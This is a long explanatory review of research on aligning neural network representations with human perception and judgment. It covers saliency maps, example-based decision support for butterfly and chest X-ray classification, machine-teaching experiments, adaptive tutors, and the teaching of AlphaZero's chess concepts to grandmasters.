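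These results are discouraging for humanlike maps. The maps helped most when the classifier relied on parts of the image where people don't look. Most people would expect it to use the animal, but the map showed that it used the snow or grass. Colin, Fel and colleagues think the maps failed with the foxes because they show where the important features are but not what they are. The highlighted parts of the two species look alike, so knowing that the ears matter doesn't help people work out which ear shape means "kit fox". Harmonizing moves the map to where people would look, which they could already guess without it.

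Fel (2024), in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, nevertheless presents the harmonizer as one response to this failure. Fel's idea is that people struggle because the models reason differently from them, and that training can bring the two closer. If so, a harmonized network might be easier to predict even without a map. No one seems to have tested this with people. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) applied the harmonizer to six networks, but it studied how well the networks predict neural responses. In the comparison of six vision transformers, agreement with human importance maps had almost no relation to how easily people located the networks' features.

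### Maps that match expectations

*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, December 2025) provides the most direct human judgments of maps before and after this kind of training. The study used small medical classifiers that had learned shortcuts. One was trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. In its training images, hospital tags appeared on half of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones, so the classifier learned to treat a tag as a sign of health.

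Their method starts with a short human description of each diagnosis. GPT-4o, a model that handles images and text, uses the description to flag which of the regions highlighted on the classifier's map are irrelevant. Further training then penalises the classifier's gradient in the irrelevant regions. The researchers showed maps from before and after this training to 18 people with a data science background who were familiar with medical imaging. In 86% of cases, participants found the later maps closer to their expectations.

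This measures plausibility. Participants compared the maps with their own idea of what should matter in an X-ray, which they could do without knowing anything about the classifier. They could have given the same answers if someone had painted the later maps by hand. Nobody asked them to predict the classifier's diagnoses or spot its mistakes.

The classifier's accuracy is better evidence that it changed. On the group of knee images where it had done worst, accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points, with no loss in overall accuracy. The classifier evidently relied less on the tags, so the lower weight they received in the later maps was probably accurate. But the people in the study couldn't have known this from the maps.

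A map that always highlights the region people expect could even make a model's mistakes harder to notice. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA Models* (2021) tested whether attention maps, which show the regions a model weights most, helped people predict whether the model would answer a question about an image correctly. People did no better with the maps than without them, and both groups were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They tended to trust an answer when the map highlighted a relevant region, and the maps misled them when that answer was wrong. If training a network to look where people look makes its map highlight the moth in every photograph, the map will highlight the moth even when the network misidentifies it as a butterfly.

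## Example-based explanations for butterflies and chest X-rays

A classifier can also justify its answer with another photograph instead of a map. This is usually the nearest neighbour, the training image closest to the input in the classifier's representation, but people may not find the two images alike. *This looks like what?* (2025) reviews classifiers that compare images with stored examples of parts. One of them gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs that may look quite unalike to people, and the review describes this mismatch between the classifier's scores and human judgement as unresolved.

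Liu and colleagues tried to close the gap by training a single network to classify images and to match people's similarity judgments. They then measured how accurately people classified images with the help of examples the network chose. This is rare evidence on whether fitting a representation to human judgments improves people's decisions.

### Training one network for two goals

They started with ResNet-18, a small network pretrained on ImageNet, and collected triplet judgments from crowdworkers, who chose which of two candidates looked more like a reference image. Eighty people made 4,000 choices about photographs of butterflies and moths, and 100 people made 2,000 choices about chest X-rays, half of which showed pneumonia.

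Training then minimised a combined loss:

loss = λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × triplet loss

The classification loss for an image is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The triplet loss is:

max(*d*(reference, chosen) − *d*(reference, other) + 1, 0)

Here *d* is the Euclidean distance between two images' representations. Training on NIGHTS used the same kind of triplet loss, but it required a gap of 0.05 instead of 1 and had no term for labels. Setting λ to 1 gives an ordinary classifier, and setting it to 0 gives a network that learns only from the human choices. Liu and colleagues mainly used 0.5.

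Suppose the reference is a tiger moth, and a person chooses another tiger moth over a peacock butterfly. The network places the chosen moth at distance 2.0 and the butterfly at 2.4, so the triplet loss is 2.0 − 2.4 + 1 = 0.6. If the network also gives the reference a 90% probability of being a moth, the classification loss is 0.105. The combined loss is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.35. Most of this comes from the triplet loss, so training mainly changes the distances between images. At distances of 1.5 and 2.7, the triplet loss is zero.

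The human choices add the most when both candidates are moths, because the labels then don't indicate which one the network should place closer to the reference.

Sometimes people chose the candidate from the wrong class, such as a butterfly that looked more like the reference moth than the other moth did. This happened in about 16% of the butterfly and moth triplets and 21% of the X-ray triplets. Liu and colleagues trained some versions of the network without these choices and used one of those versions in the butterfly experiment. It classified 97.5% of the test images correctly, as did the ordinary classifier. It matched 70.7% of people's choices on new triplets, compared with 63.1% for the ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing.

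### Three ways to use an example

The same representation can supply examples for different purposes.

| Use | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| Justification | The predicted label and the nearest example with that label |
| Neutral support | The nearest example from each class, without the prediction |
| Persuasive support | The nearest example from the predicted class and the farthest from the other class |

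If the network predicts "moth", a justification shows the moth it places closest to the photograph. Neutral support shows that moth next to the closest butterfly and leaves the decision to the user. Persuasive support shows the same moth next to the butterfly the network places farthest from the photograph, so that the moth looks like the obvious match.

Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy can't be the only goal of decision support, because a system could raise accuracy by choosing examples that push people towards its own answer. They included persuasive support to test the representation, since the contrast between the two examples should be obvious to people if the network's distances match theirs. They don't recommend this kind of support for real use.

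### How accurately people classified the images

In the butterfly experiment, each condition had 30 participants, who saw the same 40 test photographs. No participant in either experiment saw the network's predictions. One control group saw a randomly chosen example from each class.

| Examples | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary network, neutral | 60.5% | 63.8% |
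| Jointly trained network, neutral | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Ordinary network, persuasive | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Jointly trained network, persuasive | 97.8% | 90.0% |

Neutral support from the jointly trained network improved people's accuracy over random examples by 17.8 percentage points for butterflies and moths and 13.2 for X-rays, which are the paper's headline gains. The gains over the ordinary network were 34.8 and 15.3 points. Random examples are the better baseline for butterflies, because people were less accurate with the ordinary network's examples than with random ones. On X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the ordinary network's examples and random ones. No group classified the images without examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the examples improved on people's own judgment.

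The X-ray participants had no medical training beyond some basic instructions, so an accuracy of 79.1% is impressive. But the ordinary classifier was right on 97.3% of the X-rays and the jointly trained versions on 95.4% to 97.1%, so participants would have made fewer mistakes by copying either network's label. Neutral support is meant to leave the decision to people, which here would have meant much lower accuracy.

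### What the task measured

*Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reproduces the instructions for the butterfly experiment. Participants had to classify each photograph by deciding which of two labelled reference images looked more like it. Someone who knew nothing about moths could do this, so the accuracy scores mostly show how often the example from the correct class looked more like the photograph than the other example did.

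That is useful, but it isn't the same as understanding the network. Participants did not predict its answers or say when it might be wrong, so the experiment measured decision support rather than simulatability.

Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is good either. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Nearest-neighbour examples improved their accuracy, but so did heatmaps that highlighted random words.

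### A large gain from a small difference in similarity

Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare the two networks' examples directly. Each comparison showed a test image and the nearest example each network had found in the predicted class. People chose the jointly trained network's example as more similar to the test image 53% of the time for butterflies and moths, which was barely significant, and 52% of the time for X-rays, which was not significant.

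Such a small preference seems unlikely to have produced a gain of almost 35 points. Perhaps the examples from the other class produced most of the gain, since people did not compare those directly. When Liu and colleagues replaced the ordinary network's nearest example from the other class with its farthest one, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 79.5%, so the nearest one had evidently confused people.

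A simulation makes this explanation less convincing. Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues built an artificial participant from a network trained only on the human triplets. It scored 87.5% with neutral support from either network, so it did not predict the large gap between the two networks. It also judged the jointly trained network's examples from the other class to be the closer ones 97.5% of the time, which should make the task harder. Either the triplets don't capture something that people notice in these images, or the result depends on the particular networks.

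The p-value for the gap, 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, doesn't rule out the second possibility. It reflects differences among participants, who all saw the same 40 photographs with examples from one trained network per condition. Retraining a network from a different starting point might change the examples. Repeating the experiment with several separately trained copies of each network would show how much this affects the gap.

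On the X-rays, the ordinary classifier matched 57.1% or 58.8% of people's choices on new triplets, depending on the size of its representation, while the jointly trained versions matched between 56.1% and 60.2%. (The appendix also gives figures as high as 72.2%, but they conflict with its table.) By this measure, joint training hardly made the network more humanlike, yet people's accuracy rose by 15 points, so something other than closer agreement with human similarity judgments may have helped.

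One possible explanation is that filtering adds information about the labels, because it removes every choice that contradicts them. When the two candidate images come from different classes, the remaining triplets always teach the network to keep images of the same class together. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation using a simulated person.

### A simulated person who looks at the wrong traits

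The simulation used 2,000 images of insects from two fictional species. The insects vary in head size, body size, tail length and texture, but only head and body size determine the species. The simulated person judged similarity using a weighted distance over the four traits, so the experimenters could choose which traits this person noticed. For each set of weights, the experimenters generated 40,000 triplets.

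The researchers tested the effect of label information by giving the simulated person weights that usually, but not always, led to the right species. Accuracy was 89.7% with neutral support from an ordinary classifier. It fell to 72.3% with joint training on triplets derived only from the labels, and rose to 96.0% with joint training on the simulated person's own choices between two candidates of the same species, which contain no label information. This is good evidence that perception can matter apart from label information. But the control involved no real people, so it can't show what caused the gain on X-rays.

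The next table shows the results as the simulated person's perception becomes more relevant to the task. The first column gives the person's accuracy when matching each insect to the most similar of all the available examples.

| Accuracy of the person's own similarity | Neutral, ordinary network | Neutral, trained on all judgments | Neutral, trained on filtered judgments | Persuasive, trained on filtered judgments |
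|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.3% | 60.3% | 75.9% | 100% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 80.1% | 90.1% | 100% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 88.0% | 94.9% | 100% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, the person notices only tail length and texture, which have nothing to do with the species. Joint training on the filtered judgments barely changed accuracy under neutral support. Training on all the judgments made it much worse, because the network learned to treat insects as alike for irrelevant reasons. In this simulation, fitting a network to human similarity made its examples more useful only to the extent that human perception agreed with the labels or the experimenters removed the disagreements.

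Persuasive support worked perfectly even in the top row. Suppose an insect has a tail length of 2 and a texture of 7. The network predicts one species and picks an example of it with values of 2 and 6, which the person sees as 1 unit away. It picks an example of the other species with values of 9 and 1, which is √(7² + 6²), or about 9.2, units away. The person chooses the predicted species without noticing the insect's head or body.

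The network in the simulation classified every image correctly, so following it always led to the right answer. If it had predicted the wrong species, the same method would have looked for a similar example from that species and a dissimilar one from the correct species, and the person would have followed the network just as readily. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive support could increase over-reliance and work against the user when the prediction is wrong.

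Persuasive support also needs little human data. As Liu and colleagues reduced the number of triplets, accuracy under neutral support generally fell towards that of the ordinary network, but accuracy under persuasive support stayed at 100%.

Their experiments with people provide little evidence about this danger. The butterfly network was wrong on only one of the 40 test photographs. People's accuracy rose with persuasive support, including from 79.1% to 90.0% on X-rays, as one would expect if they simply followed a network that is nearly always right.

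Real people can also focus on the wrong traits, especially in unfamiliar images. Crowdworkers may judge two chest X-rays as similar because the patients have the same build, while a radiologist looks for cloudy patches in the lungs. Liu and colleagues warn that their participants may have relied on superficial features. They think the benefit may differ for experts. They have not tested this, but they still expect the jointly trained network's examples to help experts more than the ordinary network's.

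Even an expert's judgments may not fit one fixed set of distances. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) describes the psychologist Amos Tversky's long-standing objection that human similarity judgments depend on context and can be asymmetric. A person might say that a moth looks like a dead leaf but not that a dead leaf looks like a moth, whereas Euclidean distance is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky later found that distances can predict human judgments very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. People may therefore rely on different traits when judging which insects look alike than when judging which one is a moth.

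### Why not use a separate humanlike network?

A simpler design would keep the accurate classifier and use a second network, trained only on human judgments, to choose the examples. Liu and colleagues reject this design as persuasion because the second network's examples would look convincing regardless of how the classifier reached its decision. The same problem came up earlier with the moth classifier.

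A single representation avoids this mismatch, but it doesn't guarantee that the visible resemblance affected the label. Suppose a jointly trained network represents each image with two numbers. The first alone determines the label, and the second records wing colour. The new photograph is at (3, 8), one moth is at (2, 8) and another is at (3, 5). The moth at (3, 5) has the same first number as the photograph, but the moth at (2, 8) is closer overall, at a distance of 1 instead of 3. The user therefore sees the moth at (2, 8) and notices its matching wings, even though wing colour had no effect on the label.

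Something like this probably happened in the simulation. Even when the simulated person noticed only tail length and texture, 92% of the time they judged the jointly trained network's predicted-class examples to be closer than the ordinary network's. The jointly trained network had evidently learned to represent tail length and texture, although neither helps predict the species. Researchers could check for this in a real network by changing the trait that makes two images look alike and seeing whether the label changes. They could also measure distance only along the directions that affect the label.

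Even then, an ordinary classifier doesn't use the example to reach its answer. In a later chapter of the thesis, Liu writes that such examples are "hardly an explanation for the decision making process".

Another approach lets the examples affect the answer. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) take a classifier's ten most probable labels and find the nearest training image for each. A second network scores how likely each image is to show the same species as the new photograph. Multiplying these scores by the classifier's probabilities gives a new ranking. If the classifier gives Caspian tern 0.5 and elegant tern 0.4, and the second network gives their examples 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.15 and 0.36, so the answer changes to elegant tern.

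This raised one classifier's accuracy on 200 bird species from 85.8% to 88.6%. Using a second network is less of a problem here than in the design Liu and colleagues reject, because its comparisons help determine the final label. The examples still don't explain how the classifier arrived at its original probabilities. The second network also learned from species labels rather than human similarity judgments, so it may match two birds for reasons a person wouldn't see.

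### Later experiments with examples

No one seems to have repeated the joint-training experiment with new participants. Liu's later work on teaching people with concepts and examples used only simulated learners. Other researchers have tested different ways of choosing examples, but they did not fit the representation to human similarity judgments.

Nguyen and colleagues showed 60 people photographs of birds with the network's prediction and asked them to accept or reject it. They drew the photographs from a set in which the network was right on half. One group also saw five nearest neighbours from the predicted species, and the other saw one from each of the five most probable species.

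| Examples | Accepted correct predictions | Rejected wrong predictions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| Five probable species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

Showing people similar-looking birds from the predicted species led them to accept most of the network's errors. Seeing the alternatives helped them catch about half of the errors, but also made them reject more correct answers. This supports using neutral examples, even when people can see the prediction.

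At the network's actual accuracy of 88.6%, the same acceptance and rejection rates would give an overall accuracy of about 83% with examples from one species and 76% with examples from five, both lower than accepting every prediction. The examples from several species would give higher accuracy only if the network were wrong more than about 29% of the time, though they could still be worthwhile if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct answer. People might also become less suspicious if they knew that errors were rare.

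The nearest example may not be the most useful one, either. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) found that people were better at spotting a classifier's errors when they saw neighbours typical of the predicted class. They also decided faster (12.9 seconds instead of 15.7) and reported no more trust in the system. Typical examples may help because they show what a class usually looks like, while the nearest one may be an unusual member that resembles the photograph. People may also prefer representative examples when they choose for themselves. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) reports that a method designed to pick examples that jointly represent a category matched people's own selections well.

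In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) asked 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. Some X-rays came with an AI diagnosis and four images that other physicians had confirmed as showing that condition. Others came with an AI diagnosis and an optional saliency map, an AI diagnosis alone, or no AI help.

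When the AI was right, physicians were correct 69% of the time with the example images, 65% with the saliency map, 64% with the diagnosis alone and 45% without AI. The differences between the three kinds of AI help are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. When the AI was wrong, physicians were correct between 24% and 27% of the time in all four conditions. These cases were probably harder, since physicians did badly on them even without AI, but there was no sign that the examples helped physicians catch the AI's errors. The examples also illustrated the diagnosis, not how the AI reached it.

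Systems that retrieve similar past cases have produced larger but less certain gains. In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025), four pathologists' average accuracy rose from 51% to 81% when they reassessed the same cases a month later with retrieved slides. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists* found that accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6% for two readers on 28 lung scans, but the increase was not statistically significant. In both studies, the readers worked without retrieval first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Neither study compared ordinary retrieval with retrieval fitted to doctors' own similarity judgments, so they don't show whether the butterfly result extends to experts.

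## Machine teachers matched to their students

In the butterfly experiment, joint training may have changed what the network had learned about the classes as well as how it arranged the images. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) varies the two separately. It compares expert teachers who arrange the material differently from their students with less reliable teachers who arrange it as the students do. This comparison matters in practice because making a network more humanlike can make it less accurate, as training on NIGHTS did to DINOv2.

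### One labelled example per class

The 2025 version of the paper, *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, calls the experimental setting GRADE. Items sit on a square grid, and each belongs to a class, such as a column or a quadrant. The teacher, a computer program, reveals the label of one item from each class, and the student labels the rest. In the simulations, the student is also a program, which gives each item the label of the nearest revealed item.

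An item's representation is its position on the grid. The researchers create a mismatch by swapping items in the teacher's copy of the grid. They measure alignment by correlating the distances between items on the two grids, as in representational similarity analysis. The teacher finds the centre of each class on its own grid and uses that centre to choose an example. The researchers make a teacher less expert by giving it wrong labels for some items.

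In an invented example, nine items are arranged in a three-by-three grid. Items 1, 4 and 7 belong to class A, items 2, 5 and 8 to class B, and items 3, 6 and 9 to class C. Teachers reveal the item nearest the centre of each class.

| Row | Student's grid | Mismatched expert's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 2, 6 |
| Middle | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 8, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 5, 9 |

A teacher with the same grid as the student reveals items 4, 5 and 6. Each remaining item is directly above or below the revealed item from its own class, so the student labels all six correctly.

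The mismatched expert has the right label for every item, and each class still fills one column of its grid. But its middle row is 1, 8 and 3, so it reveals the labels of those three items. On the student's grid, 7 and 9 are both next to 8, so the student wrongly puts them in class B. Item 2 is next to 1 and 3 but two steps from 8, so the student puts it in A or C, which is also wrong. The student gets three of the six remaining items right. The alignment between the two grids is about 0.37.

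Now suppose the teacher with the student's grid wrongly puts items 3 and 9 in class A, an error rate of 22%. Item 4 is still the member nearest the centre of the teacher's class A, and item 6 is the only one left in its class C. The teacher therefore reveals items 4, 5 and 6 with the right labels, and the student labels everything correctly, including the two items the teacher had wrong. A wrong label on a revealed item would cause more errors, because the student would give that label to the neighbouring items too.

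In simulations by Sucholutsky and colleagues, students also sometimes learned more from an aligned teacher with errors than from a more accurate but less aligned one. Among teachers with the same error rate, higher alignment helped unless that rate was too high. The results were similar for different grid sizes and numbers of classes. These results follow partly from the design, since the simulated student uses only distances on the grid, and people might learn differently.

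### The experiment with 480 people

The researchers then had 480 people act as students. Half saw a six-by-six grid of blank cells, and half saw a seven-by-seven grid of stick-figure dinosaurs. The dinosaurs differed in nine features, such as neck length and body length, and the researchers placed similar ones near each other. The classes were either quadrants or columns, and each teacher had one of six levels of alignment. This made 24 conditions with 20 people each.

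People generally labelled more items correctly when the teacher's grid was more like theirs. The table shows the correlation between a teacher's alignment and its students' average accuracy.

| Items | Quadrants | Columns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank cells | 0.91 (p = 0.013) | 0.59 (p = 0.221) | 0.59 (p = 0.054) |
| Dinosaurs | 0.52 (p = 0.286) | 0.86 (p = 0.027) | 0.63 (p = 0.037) |

When alignment was 0.1 higher, accuracy was on average 2.1 percentage points higher for blank cells and 1.4 points higher for dinosaurs. The direction is consistent, but each of the four correlations for quadrants or columns is based on only six group averages, and only two of them are significant.

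A teacher that made no errors and had an alignment of 0.3 did about as well as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. But no participant had a teacher that made errors. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers randomly changed labels in the answer key afterwards and marked the same answers again.

The comparison can't be a general rule. At the average rate for blank cells, raising alignment from 0.3 to 0.8 would add about 10.5 points. Suppose a student labels 80% of items correctly with four classes. If 40% of the labels in the key change at random, the student's expected score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 / 3, or about 51%, a loss of 29 points. Higher alignment could make up for that loss only where it helped much more than average or where students were already doing badly.

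Changing the key also has different effects from giving the teacher wrong labels. In the three-by-three example, the teacher's mistakes about items 3 and 9 don't lower the student's score, but changing those two labels in the key would lower it by two marks out of six. A real mistake on a revealed item, however, could mislead the student about a whole column, and changing the key doesn't reproduce that effect. So the experiment is decent evidence that alignment helps people learn in this task, but weak evidence about how many errors alignment can offset.

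The pattern was less clear for column-shaped classes, especially with the most aligned teachers. Participants often didn't use the nearest revealed item, and several filled the grid with repeating patterns. Sucholutsky and colleagues think people strongly expect classes not to form columns. If so, a good teacher has to consider how people generalise from examples as well as how they arrange the items.

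Even the dinosaur experiment defined alignment by grid positions. The researchers didn't measure how similar the participants themselves found the dinosaurs, for example with triplet judgments. Participants also had only one lesson and couldn't find out how reliable their teacher was. The teacher didn't explain how it had chosen its examples or reached its labels. The experiment therefore tested how well people learned a subject from a machine, and they could do well without understanding the machine.

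### Teaching people to recognise moths and skin lesions

*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar but less direct result with more realistic images. The researchers taught novices to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign and pre-cancerous colon tissue. They used adversarially trained networks, whose scores for the correct label help predict how often people recognise an image. The novices began with images that the networks scored as easy. The researchers also altered the pixels to raise the networks' scores for the correct label, which enlarged the distinctive wing spots of one moth, for example. They phased out both kinds of help, then tested people on ordinary images.

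People trained this way classified 60% of the moths correctly, compared with 47% for people who had trained on random, unaltered images. For skin lesions, accuracy was 47% versus 38%. Guessing would give 25% in both tasks. Training also took 20% to 23% less time in all three tasks. These results are good evidence that a network can help people learn real categories, but weaker evidence that the network has to be humanlike, because no group learned from images chosen and altered by an ordinary network.

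Every learner followed the same schedule, and Talbot and colleagues suggest that adapting it to each person's progress might work better. They also warn that the method can make a category look too uniform. Strongly altered images of benign moles tended to become smooth blobs, hiding how much real moles vary. Most of the skin images came from people with pale skin, so altering a melanoma to look more typical could teach doctors to recognise it on pale skin and miss it on dark skin.

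### One teacher with many students

A teacher can't always match everyone in a class. Suppose a second student with the same grid as the mismatched expert joins the three-by-three lesson. Revealing 4, 5 and 6 gives the first student a perfect score but leaves the second with three out of six. Revealing 1, 8 and 3 does the reverse. No set of three examples, one per class, guarantees both students a perfect score, because each student needs all three items to be in the same row of their own grid, and no such set meets that condition in both grids.

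Sucholutsky and colleagues studied this problem with simulated students. They gave some teachers access to the students' grids. Each of these teachers drew 100 random sets of examples, predicted how each student would do with each set, and used the set with the highest predicted average. This raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points for students who were unlike the other students and teachers, if the group was small.

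A teacher with no errors could teach a whole cluster of 50 students with nearly identical grids before performance began to drop. Teachers with more errors could teach fewer. Average accuracy fell as classes grew, because the same few examples had to suit more arrangements.

Another simulation assigned each student to the teacher expected to help that student most, given the teacher's alignment and error rate. With 1,000 varied students and 30 teachers, average accuracy was 39%, the same as when everyone had the most accurate teacher. Random assignment gave 33%, and the best possible assignment gave 49%. The matching method did help the top tenth of students, who scored 61% instead of 57%. Good matching could therefore have helped a lot, but a rough estimate of who suits whom captured little of that gain. No people took part in these simulations, so they don't show how large the problem is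 in a real classroom.

### Whose representation?

People differ in how they arrange concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings and feature judgments for words. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. People were also strongly inclined to assume, wrongly, that others meant the same thing by a word as they did. A user may therefore not realise that an explanation relies on a slightly different concept from theirs.

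But researchers usually call a model humanlike because it matches people on average. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that averaging can make the match seem more general than it is. Suppose three quarters of people group dolphins with cows because both are mammals, and a quarter group them with sharks because both swim. A model that always groups dolphins with cows would score 75% but disagree with the same quarter of people every time. If many of those people are young children, the model could teach children badly even though it matches people well on average.

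An expert may need finer distinctions than the average person makes, while a patient may group illnesses by how they feel rather than by cause. A model that suits one of them may confuse the other. This is a reason to be cautious about networks trained on pooled judgments, such as AligNet's student models, even if people in general turn out to find their features clearer.

One alternative is to fit a model to an individual. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* reports that people's similarity judgments correlate with their own brain activity, and uses those judgments to fine-tune a separate model for each person. This suggests the differences between people aren't just noise, but it doesn't show that a person would learn more from their own model than from an average one.

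### Tutors that adapt to the learner

Recent tutoring systems mostly adapt to something simpler. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-month trial in which students at ten Taipei high schools learned to program in Python. All had the same chatbot tutor. For half of them, the system also chose the difficulty of each practice problem, using estimates of the student's starting level, highest attainable level and learning speed. The other half worked through the problems in a fixed order.

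Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. The gain was 0.215 for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. But the system estimated how much students had mastered, not how they organised the ideas, so two students with the same estimate could misunderstand Python in different ways. Chung and colleagues think the adaptive problems helped mainly by keeping students engaged.

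Other systems try to work out what a student has misunderstood. For example, a student who says that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5 is probably using the rule for addition. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) presents ATOM, a program that infers which misconception best explains a student's answers, then picks examples to correct it. Ross and Andreas tested it on people who had to work out a hidden mathematical function after a partly wrong hint. People learned more efficiently from ATOM's examples than from random ones.

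However, they learned about as well from GPT-4. ATOM correctly identified which of two misconceptions a person had 71% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Good examples may therefore have helped more than an accurate picture of the student. The experiment with people had no teacher that chose good examples without adapting them to the student, so it can't separate the two effects. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) later trained language models to simulate students' errors and infer the misconceptions behind them. The training improved accuracy at both, which could make such tutors better at diagnosis.

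No one seems to have published a trial of a tutor that measures how each learner arranges concepts and chooses its explanations to fit. A perfect match might not be the goal anyway, because learning often means changing that arrangement. *Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students* followed people taking an introductory computer science course. Students whose brain activity was more like experts' did better in the final exam, and individual students did better on the concepts for which their activity was closer to the experts'. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tutor should start from the learner's arrangement and move it towards an expert's. That is harder when no human expert has the right arrangement yet, as with the chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters.

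## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. If people can learn only from models that organise things as they do, they should struggle to learn AlphaZero's concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* by extracting concepts from the network and teaching them to four world champions. All four then matched AlphaZero's choices more often, but the study had no control group.

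*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations, although nothing in its training rewarded resembling humans. The experiment with grandmasters therefore tests whether people who share many concepts with a network can learn particular ones they don't share.

### Finding a concept in the network

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a direction in the network's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and compared it with one it rated lower. If a plan lies behind the preferred line, some direction should be more active at each step of that line than at the same step of the other. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison.)

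Many directions can meet this condition, so the method picks the one with the smallest total weight:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + …, so that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

Here *v* is the concept, and *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations in the preferred line and the other line. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the invented example below requires a gap of at least 1.

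| Step | Preferred line | Other line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 1, 3) | (3, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

The direction (0, 1, 2) gives a gap of 1 at both steps, and its weights add up to 3. The direction (0.5, 0, 0) gives the same gaps with weights that add up to only 0.5, so the method selects it. This direction uses only the first unit, which makes it less likely to mix several ideas. The real layers have up to 16,384 units, and the researchers added more conditions by comparing lines that split off later in the search.

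The researchers looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, using positions where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other.

### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Schut and colleagues next tested whether another program could learn each concept. They collected positions where the same direction distinguished AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

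Students learned a concept faster from positions that illustrated it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of these illustrative positions, a student played the concept's test positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. However, students trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random ones. The concept positions may therefore be good training material in general, regardless of the concept they illustrate.

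This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then checked whether the remaining concepts were new to people. They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

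The novelty filter can't prove that no player has ever had the idea. A grandmaster might know a plan but rarely get a chance to use it, so it would seldom appear in the games.

The teachability filter also limits the conclusion. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of transfer, so their success is weak evidence about the rest of the network. The other 97.6% of concepts may still be teachable. The paper attributes that figure to the rule for choosing a student that hadn't yet learned the concept, so the filter may have removed many concepts because weaker versions had already learned them. Passing the filter also doesn't guarantee that people can learn a concept, because an earlier AlphaZero probably organises chess much more like the final version than a grandmaster does, and such a match can make learning easier.

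### Four world champions

Each player first chose moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with the continuations AlphaZero chose. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told the players which positions shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

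| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

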